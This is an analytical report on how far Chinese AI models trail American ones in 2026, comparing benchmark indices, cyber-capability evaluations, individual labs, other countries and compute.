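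Even for a single model, the lag depends heavily on the test. Hindustan Times puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind on Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. On two private tests, the model was seven months behind on unusual machine-learning problems and a year behind on common-sense trick questions. Yet it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new exam of office work that Z.ai could not have trained it for. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thought one could argue for a lag of four to seven months. This was a judgment that set aside several of the model's weaknesses, including poor generalization to unfamiliar tasks.

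### Is the lag shrinking?

The table lists the main estimates of general capability through July 2026.

| Date | Source | Models | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 and o1 | Developer's mathematics and coding tests | 1 month |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch's index, near-ties count as equal | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
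| April 2026 | DeepSeek's results, interpreted by CAISI | V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | Trend lines from 16 benchmarks and 35 models | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open model and best model overall since January | Epoch's index | 4 months on average (6 under the strict rule) |
| By June 2026 | Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models | Public tests; private tests | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |
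| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Hindustan Times | GLM-5.2 | Closest Western model | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Closest American model | 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | Epoch's index, several counting methods | 4.4 to 6.1 months |

The last column shows little about the trend because the method changes from row to row. For example, the two-month and eight-month figures for April are for the same model.

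A fairer comparison applies one method to several Chinese models. The next table uses Epoch's scores to measure each model's lag on its release day, first from the frontier model scoring just above it and then from the one just below. Each row uses scores from a single edition of the index, except R1's, where the rivals' scores come from a later edition.

| Chinese model | Release date | Lag, counting from the model above | Lag, counting from the model below |
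|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 1.1 months (o1) | 4.3 months (o1-mini) |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months (o3) | 3.8 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 7.5 months (o3) | 8.0 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 5.0 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.4 months (GPT-5 Pro) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) |

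On these numbers, the lag widened in the second half of 2025 and narrowed in the first half of 2026. Much of this movement comes from the timing of releases. Alibaba's Qwen3 model nearly matched o3 in July 2025, but no Chinese model in Epoch's data passed o3 until Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Until then, China's lag grew by a month every month, reaching 9.4 months the day before Kimi K2.5 came out.

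So the lag can more than double within half a year and then fall overnight, even if both countries improve at a steady average pace. It is near its lowest on the day of a big Chinese release. Headlines tend to appear on those days, and estimates made then will overstate how close China usually is.

The uncertainty in the scores is also large compared with the changes in the lag. Kimi K3's lag could be from about three to eight months, a range that contains almost every other figure in the table. With only five models, a real narrowing of a month or two would be impossible to distinguish from luck.

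The evidence best supports a roughly steady lag of around half a year from mid-2025 to July 2026, with some signs of narrowing in the last few months. After GLM-5.2 came out, Tveit Ihle also thought America's lead was steady, and he saw no evidence of the widening that some people had expected. R1 may have been closer to the frontier than any Chinese model since, but thezvi thought GLM-5.2 was probably closer than R1 had been.

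One analysis finds that the lead is shrinking rather than holding steady. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% by October. These percentages are differences in benchmark scores, so they don't show how many months behind Chinese models are.

At the other extreme, Qian wrote in December, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general frontier capability. This is true of the broad measurements above, but it leaves open whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

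### The estimates of late 2026

A late-November Tom's Hardware article gives two larger figures. One is a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which the article attributes to Epoch AI. The other is that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

The first figure almost certainly comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. It found that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's separate index of cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3's overall lag could be longer or shorter, just as GLM-5.2's overall lag differed from its cyber lag.

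Other well-known figures for the same models also concern cyber. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 was about its cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate that open models trail by four to seven months on hacking tests. The estimate is a range because GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. None of these figures can extend the general series beyond July.

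The nine-month figure is a projection, not a measurement. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap would grow to an estimated nine months if tighter export controls and new barriers to distillation slowed Chinese developers further. As evidence, it cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips and a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with the barriers to distillation. Both reports give reasons to expect a longer lag, but neither measures it.

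The article's current standings don't settle the matter either. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by a large margin, 18 points, on Artificial Analysis's index. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and the tests it added put Chinese models slightly further behind. Comparing these scores with the summer's would therefore mix the effect of the new method with any change in the models.

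Based on Epoch's September data, China's lag on 30 November would have been about nine months (8.9) only if no Chinese model had by then passed GPT-5.4 Pro, the next frontier model above Kimi K3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-5.4 Pro but not GPT-5.5 Pro, the lag would have been 7.3 months, and if it had passed both, the lag would have been shorter still.

A nine-month lag is therefore possible, but only if Chinese labs' best models had barely improved since July. A lag that long would not have been unusual, since it was slightly longer in January 2026, just before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

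## Why do some reports find almost no gap?

Most reports of near-parity in 2026 repeat either Stanford's March figure of 2.7% or one of a series of figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, so they rest on fewer measurements than the number of headlines suggests. The underlying scores are real, but dividing one score by another doesn't show how far behind China is, and in Stanford's case the resulting percentage is meaningless.

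### Stanford's 2.7%

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into Elo-like ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

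On this scale, the difference between two ratings gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So Opus 4.6 should win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with Dola-Seed, leaving ties aside. Two equal models would win 50 each.

The percentage depends on where Arena's rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding or subtracting the same number from every rating would change the percentage a great deal without changing any of the predicted votes.

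| Change to every rating | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Gap in percent | Votes for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Stanford's data allow a rough conversion of the gap into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap that Stanford HAI called "effectively closed" represents about five months, which is close to the lag that most other measurements show.

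Arena's ratings did converge before that. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, notes that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A gap of 300 points means the leader wins about 85% of the votes. But the convergence was over by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was only five points behind OpenAI's o1. By the time headlines such as Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) appeared, the gap had grown to 39 points, wider than the 22 points that separated the four leading American companies.

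Votes on everyday requests make models of different strength look more alike than they are. If two models both handle a request well, voters choose the answer that reads better, and a model that could also solve much harder problems gets no credit for it. Stanford HAI used ratings that correct for style, but no correction can reveal an ability that the requests didn't require.

Companies can also adapt their models to Arena. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that companies gain an advantage if they can test several variants of a model privately. Training on more Arena data also improved results on tests derived from Arena. Adapting models this way could favor either country, depending on whose companies do it more.

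### Bloomberg's 6% and 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 6% in June, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports, and to 3% by October. China Daily credits its own 3% to Bloomberg Intelligence, so it is not a separate measurement. The same China Daily article also quotes Stanford's 2.7%, but that figure measures something different, so the similar numbers don't show that two independent studies found nearly the same gap.

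The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind the 3% figure. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) identifies the Anthropic model as Claude Fable 5.1.

LiveBench tests mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. According to *LiveBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, its developers keep adding questions drawn from recent competitions, research papers and news, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A program marks the answers against known correct ones, so personal taste doesn't affect the score.

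Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so it makes sense to say that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 2.8% less than Fable 5.1. One could equally compare the points they missed, 18.9 and 16.6, and report that V4.1 Flash missed 14% more. Neither percentage can be converted into months without knowing when American models first reached V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1.

The gap on LiveBench does seem small, and not only because scores are near the maximum. CAISI measured a 14-fold gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the odds of solving a task. A gap that large would turn a score of 81 into about 98, but Fable 5.1 scored only 83.4. Unless many of the unsolved questions are faulty, Fable 5.1 and the model that scored 81 are close in the skills LiveBench tests.

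Those skills are only part of what people want from a frontier model. On the Artificial Analysis index in late October, which gives much more weight to long practical tasks, V4.1 Flash had 32 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. DeepSeek's model was also below Claude Haiku 5.5, which had 36. A model that is 3% behind on one respected test can therefore be 45% behind on another a month later. (The American leader had changed in between, but a new release from Anthropic can hardly account for a difference of that size.)

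The gap also looks wider in LiveBench's ranking than in its scores. The best Chinese model, V4.1 Flash, came sixth, 2.3 points behind the leader, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. With scores this close, small changes to the questions could move a model several places.

The fall from 15% to 3% probably reflects some real Chinese progress, but the speed of the fall is hard to interpret because new models arrived on both sides and the test's difficulty changes as its questions are replaced. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figures, called the performance of DeepSeek's model "comparable" to that of leading American systems but cautioned that such rankings shift.

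### The moving scale of Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tests models itself and combines the results into one score, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. Newspapers quote its ranking more than any other, but the company used five versions of its index between January and October 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 in January because the company had replaced three of the easier tests.

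Comparing scores from different versions leads to strange conclusions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 in July, according to The Next Web (2026), and its successor GLM-5.3 scored 32 on version 5 in October. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Taken at face value, these scores would suggest that Z.ai's models got much worse and Anthropic's barely improved in five months.

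The same problem affects Kimi K3's fall from third place in July to ninth by mid-September. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* attributes this to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. They probably explain most of the fall, but the tests had also changed. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the saturated science test GPQA Diamond and gave more weight to tests with private questions, on which Chinese models tend to do worse.

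The largest change came on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the first to draw mostly on private datasets. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, puts the share of private questions or hidden answers at 60%. Under version 4.3, the best open model was three points behind the leader. Under version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Opus 5.5 at 58. Tom's Hardware described the effect of the new tests on Chinese models as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that quadrupled.

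By late November, Fable 5.2 was 18 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro was also the best Chinese model under version 4.3, nine of those points came from changing the tests and six from new American releases. The new tests may well be better, in which case the three-point gap was the misleading one.

The open-weight gap in version 5 also depends on whether K3.1 Pro counts as an open model. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by 4 November but had not yet done so when the index came out. The gap is 12 points if K3.1 Pro is included. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

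Even when the tests stay fixed, the Artificial Analysis index can give a much shorter lag than Epoch's. In July, scaling01 applied the same methods to both and found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

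scaling01 blames the weights, which the company sets by hand and without regard to how difficult each test is. At the time, agentic work (tasks that a model carries out in many steps with software tools) and short coding problems made up 58% of the index. They are also what Chinese labs are best at. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is a fair description and no insult.

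Artificial Analysis describes its index as an English-language test suite, and testing in English works against Chinese models. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. The American lead may therefore be smaller for users in China than it is on the index.

### Ahead in web pages, behind in hacking

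Axios's July headline that China had erased America's lead relied heavily on Kimi K3's first place in Arena's votes on web pages. The Indian broadcaster NDTV said Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top that ranking.

In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 points out that none tested hacking, biology, chemistry, very long documents or serious mathematics. Including those subjects changes how the models compare.

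| Test | Best Chinese result | Leading American result |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, by Arena votes (July) | Kimi K3, first place | Lower |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work (October) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | Lower |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions (October) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (October) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier (July) | Kimi K3, about 39% | Close to 90% |
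| ExploitBench, full control of the target (July) | Kimi K3, 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |

Where a row names a Kimi model, another Chinese model may have done slightly better, but none is known to have come near the American result. On FrontierMath, the difference between 39% and 90% is a factor of 14 in the odds, the same as CAISI's overall gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. How well a Chinese model compares can also depend on whether it is used for programming or science. K3.1 Pro led every American model on Terminal-Bench but scored only about half as much as GPT-6 Astra on the scientific version.

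The hacking results come from a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which CAISI (2026) published a week after Kimi K3's launch. One of its two main tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for reaching milestones, such as making the program crash, and the last milestone is being able to run any code on the target.

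Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it earned all of its credit on the lower milestones and never gained full control, while the most capable American models did so in about half of the tasks. To an attacker who needs a finished exploit, that difference would matter more than the 32% score.

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

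The institutes called these results preliminary. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and ExploitBench covers flaws in a single piece of software. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. Kimi K3's success therefore shows that it can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has initial access, not that it could break into a well-guarded company. Still, these simplifications applied to every model, and the difference between 0 and 20 tasks out of 41 is far too large to be luck.

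UK AISI separately estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, which sounds more favorable to China. NDTV reported this as a finding about AI models in general, and quoted a technology executive who said that "what took 10 months now takes four" and that the gap would soon disappear. He had compared the top of the 2025 range, six to ten months, with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint fell by a much smaller amount, from eight months to five and a half.

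The two findings are compatible because, if the leading models are improving quickly, a model can be only months behind them and still unable to do the things that worry governments most. In July, GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI based its estimate on, got only to step 11 of the simulated attack, while the best American models got almost to the end.

### What public scores leave out

Public rankings leave out models that only a lab's own staff or selected customers can use. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, as ChinaTalk believes, public rankings understate the American lead.

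scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, would score 161 on Epoch's index, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3. Including it widens the gap in points but doesn't change Kimi K3's calendar lag, because public American models had already passed Kimi K3's level by March. Showing a longer lag would require evidence that a lab privately had a model at Kimi K3's level well before the public releases of February and March.

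Restricted models have a larger effect on catch-up time. scaling01's trend line for China reaches Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone would reach it in a little under nine months. These extrapolated lags are all clearly longer than Kimi K3's lag of about five months.

Top scores can overstate the lead for someone choosing a model to use, because they can be expensive to reach. Running the Artificial Analysis tests on Fable 5 in June cost $9,940, twice as much as on Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. In October, Opus 5.5 needed its highest effort setting to reach 58 points, at $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting it cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, well below K3.1 Pro's 46. The highest setting is the right one for measuring what a model can do, but few customers will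 pay for it on every task.

Counting the tokens each model uses usually makes the measured American lead larger. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning tokens than American models to get the same result. It also has 2.8 trillion parameters, whereas a remark by the head of the software company Cursor suggests that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. A larger model that produces more tokens needs more chips to do the same work. Scores that ignore this understate the American lead, even if a low price per token hides the difference from customers.

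The hardest bias to assess is tuning, where a developer trains a model to do well on the tests that people watch. It most helps the developers who do it most. In 2025, critics accused Meta, an American company, of tuning Llama 4 for Arena, which Meta disputed. But evidence from 2026 suggests that tuning makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Tveit Ihle found Chinese models about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones, and their gap on the Artificial Analysis index quadrupled when most of its questions became private.

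IT之家 concluded that the new version had corrected inflated scores. That is only part of the explanation, because version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and Chinese models could be worse at those without having been tuned to any benchmark. Chinese models also did well on one of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, which consists of 132 tasks from real software projects and counts a solution only if the project's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, behind Opus 5.5 but ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

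LiveBench is an even better reason to doubt that tuning explains everything. It uses new questions so that models can't have memorized them, yet it shows one of the smallest gaps. But labs can still train on questions of the same type. Chinese labs may have become very good at problems with short, checkable answers, which are easy to train on, while remaining months behind on work that has no such training material.

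## How do individual labs and other countries compare?

A country leads as long as any one of its companies does, so a national lead can be steady while the companies keep overtaking each other. This is roughly what has happened in the US since early 2024.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. No model since has led for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks.

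The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". Epoch AI's September data also contain 17 changes of leading model, but only nine were from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led between February 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI led for nearly three quarters of that time, Anthropic for a little under a quarter and Google for about six weeks.

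Epoch counts any increase in score, however small, so some of these changes are practically ties. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June by 0.8 points. In the edition Epoch used for its count, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead, so which company led in the summer of 2026 depends on the edition.

According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the record passed from one company to another 12 times up to November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new high of 174 points. That is about six points above the trend line Epoch had drawn in September, or five months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic may have started to pull away, but its rivals responded quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists release dates of 9 November for Fable 5.2, 17 November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 November for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

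### Each company's best and worst

The next table shows how far each company has been behind the frontier since July 2024, based on the September data. A company's lag starts from the first frontier model that scored above the company's best score.

| Company | Shortest lag | Longest lag | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 (in the lead) | 2.8 months (September 2026) | 2.8 months |
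| Anthropic | 0 (in the lead) | 7.3 months (November 2025) | 0 |
| Google | 0 (in the lead) | 8.0 months (August 2026) | 5.9 months |
| xAI | 2.8 months (July 2025) | 10.1 months (February 2026) | 6.8 months |
| Meta | 1.1 months (July 2024) | 18.8 months (April 2026) | 6.8 months |
| Mistral (France) | 3.5 months (July 2024) | 20.5 months (September 2026) | 20.5 months |

Every company except OpenAI has at some point been at least seven months behind the frontier, which is the average lag Epoch found for China. On 23 November 2025, Anthropic's best model and China's best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, were both 7.3 months behind, but Anthropic was in the lead less than seven months later.

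Anthropic's 7.3-month lag would shrink to 3.5 months if near-ties counted as equal, because its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was only 0.1 points below OpenAI's o3. Globaia also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, thinks Anthropic's low scores in 2025 could mean either that it really was behind or that other companies had tuned their earlier models more to the benchmarks.

Google's position changed even faster. On 1 September 2026, its best model on Epoch's index was 0.2 points below Kimi K3. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Moonshot and Z.ai. But PYMNTS reported that when Fable 5.2 took first place on the same index in November, it overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's low ranking in September was partly due to timing, since nearly all the Gemini models it released between March and August were from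 its smaller, cheaper Flash line.

### xAI and Meta

A lead is easier to challenge if newcomers can reach the frontier. xAI is the best test of whether they can, because Elon Musk founded it in 2023, when GPT-4 was already out. About two years later, in July 2025, it released Grok 4, which scored 0.6 points below the leading model, well within the margin of error.

Getting there also took a huge amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch calls both estimates speculative, but if they are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI for a weaker model. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model took roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored only about two points lower.

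xAI couldn't keep up the pace. It had no better model on the index for seven months after Grok 4, and by then it was ten months behind. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was still 6.3 points below the leader. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, suggested in November that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, should probably give up and rent out its compute instead.

Meta started from a stronger position and fell much further. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was about a point below the leading model. Llama 4 was almost seven months behind when it came out in April 2025. Meta then built a new AI lab and had no better model on Epoch's index until it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The day before that release, Meta was 18.8 months behind, further than China has been at any time since 2023. Muse Spark cut the lag to 4.6 months.

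By September 2026, Meta ranked third among companies on the Artificial Analysis index. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, against 53 for the two leading models. Epoch has no estimate of the compute behind Muse Spark, so it is unclear how much of Meta's recovery came from spending and how much from better research.

The cases of xAI and Meta suggest that a rich company can get close to the frontier within a year or two, but that money alone doesn't put it in front. Neither company has ever led Epoch's index. Still, Meta went from 19 months behind to five with one release, so a lag of seven months doesn't by itself prove that a lead is safe.

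However, both companies are American and could buy the best chips in large numbers, so their success is much better evidence that American companies can catch up than that Chinese companies can.

A third American newcomer, the start-up Thinking Machines, also got fairly close. It released its first models in July 2026, and the better one scored 150.2. That was nine months behind the frontier, but higher than any model from outside the US and China, if Google DeepMind counts as American.

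### Mistral and other countries

Again leaving DeepMind aside, Mistral is the only developer outside the US and China with a 2026 model in Epoch's September data. Mistral Large 2 was 2.5 points below the leader in July 2024, while Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, was 19 points below.

Mistral's Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind the frontier when it was released, or 13 months if a near-tie with OpenAI's o1 counts as equal. Mistral has improved by 15 points in under two years, but the frontier has improved by about twice as much. Unlike Chinese companies, Mistral doesn't face an American ban on buying advanced chips, so access to them is evidently not enough to stay near the frontier.

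The Gulf's best score is much older. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. It scored 111.7, more than 14 points below GPT-4. The institute's Falcon 2, a much smaller model from May 2024, scored lower, and the index includes no later Gulf model.

No Korean, Japanese or Canadian model has a score in the September data. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few benchmark results, so these countries may still have good ones. But Epoch tries especially hard to include any model that might be at the frontier, so the lack of scores makes it unlikely that any of these countries was close to it.

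### What does Britain have?

Even if all of Google's models count as British, Britain held the record on Epoch's index for only about six weeks between February 2024 and September 2026.

DeepMind's London base gives Britain people who know how to build a frontier model, and some of them may later start or join British companies. But Alphabet owns the models and controls the compute that DeepMind needs to train them. If Alphabet moved the work to California, Britain might keep many of the researchers, but it would have no frontier model.

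No British-owned developer seems to train models near the frontier. The most recent one on Epoch's index is Stability AI, whose Stable Beluga 2 scored 116.8 in July 2023, nine points below GPT-4. That model was adapted from Meta's Llama 2.

The UK government has a $675 million Sovereign AI fund, which UK AISI will help to direct, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. By Stanford's figures, American private investors put more than that into AI on an average day in 2025. The fund could help British companies find a specialty, but it is far too small to pay for a rival to OpenAI.

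Britain's other asset is early access to American models. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 around its release in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final version and that companies do not have to follow its advice. The institute still gets access to new models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* names it among the outside testers of Fable 5.2.

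UK AISI gives British ministers a better understanding of the frontier than most governments have, but no say in who may use the models. The institute had helped to test Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing by several groups had found no universal jailbreak. The US government still took the model offline in June 2026, as Towards AI's *TAI #209* describes. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that allied governments were frustrated at depending on American approval for access to models.

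### How deep is China's field?

Gul sees China's many developers as a strength, because the field doesn't depend on any one company and strong newcomers keep appearing. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which Gul says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model ranked in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between AI models.

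But OpenRouter's ranking measures use, not capability. On Epoch's index, only four companies held the Chinese lead in the year to July 2026: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The lead changed companies ten times in China and three times in the US. If a new model has to win by more than a point, it changed six times in China and twice in the US.

To compare depth, the table ranks each country's companies by their best model's Epoch score for 1 September 2026 and matches them up by rank.

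| Rank within the country | American company | Chinese company | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, 162.5 | Moonshot, 157.3 | 5.2 points |
| 2 | OpenAI, 161.7 | Alibaba, 156.4 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | Google, 157.1 | DeepSeek, 155.2 | 1.9 points |
| 4 | xAI, 156.2 | Z.ai, 152.0 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | Meta, 155.2 | MiniMax, 147.8 | 7.4 points |

On these scores, the American field was stronger at every rank. The lower rows probably understate China's depth, because the September data omit recent models from ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan, as well as Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which Artificial Analysis ranked as one of the two best open-weight models that month. But tuning to benchmarks may have inflated the Chinese scores.

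The table also shows that America's lead in September depended on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic had stopped work then, OpenAI would have kept America more than four points ahead of Moonshot. If both had stopped, America's best model would have been Google's, and China would have been level or very slightly ahead. By November, Google was back near the top, so losing any two companies would have threatened the lead less.

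China would have lost less if its leading lab had failed. Without Moonshot, its best score would have fallen by 0.9 points and its lag would have stayed at 5.9 months, because Alibaba's model was in the same bracket. As Gul argues, this makes China hard to eliminate as a competitor. But it doesn't bring China closer to the lead. To take the lead, at least one Chinese company would need a better model than any American one.

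Dispersion may even make such a model less likely, because the companies have to share scarce chips. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in the whole year, enough for three projects of that size but far too few for dozens.

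## How much of the lead rests on computing power?

The US has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about half a year. Compute matters, since Chinese developers say a lack of chips is slowing them down. But nearly four years of American export controls had not clearly lengthened the lag by the summer of 2026.

### What labs do with their chips

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then improves it at particular tasks. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Labs also need chips to test new ideas on a small scale before they risk an expensive run. After release, every copy of the model that answers customers' requests occupies chips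 as well.

With more compute, a lab can pre-train a larger model, train it on more practice problems, and test a hundred ideas in the time a lab with less compute needs for ten. It can also serve more customers and spend the revenue on more chips.

The balance between these uses has shifted quickly. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was projected to take 7% by late 2026. Post-training was projected to grow from about 5% to 55% over the same period.

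Pre-training still needs a lot of chips, even at 7% of these companies' compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025, and 7% of that is about 120,000. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

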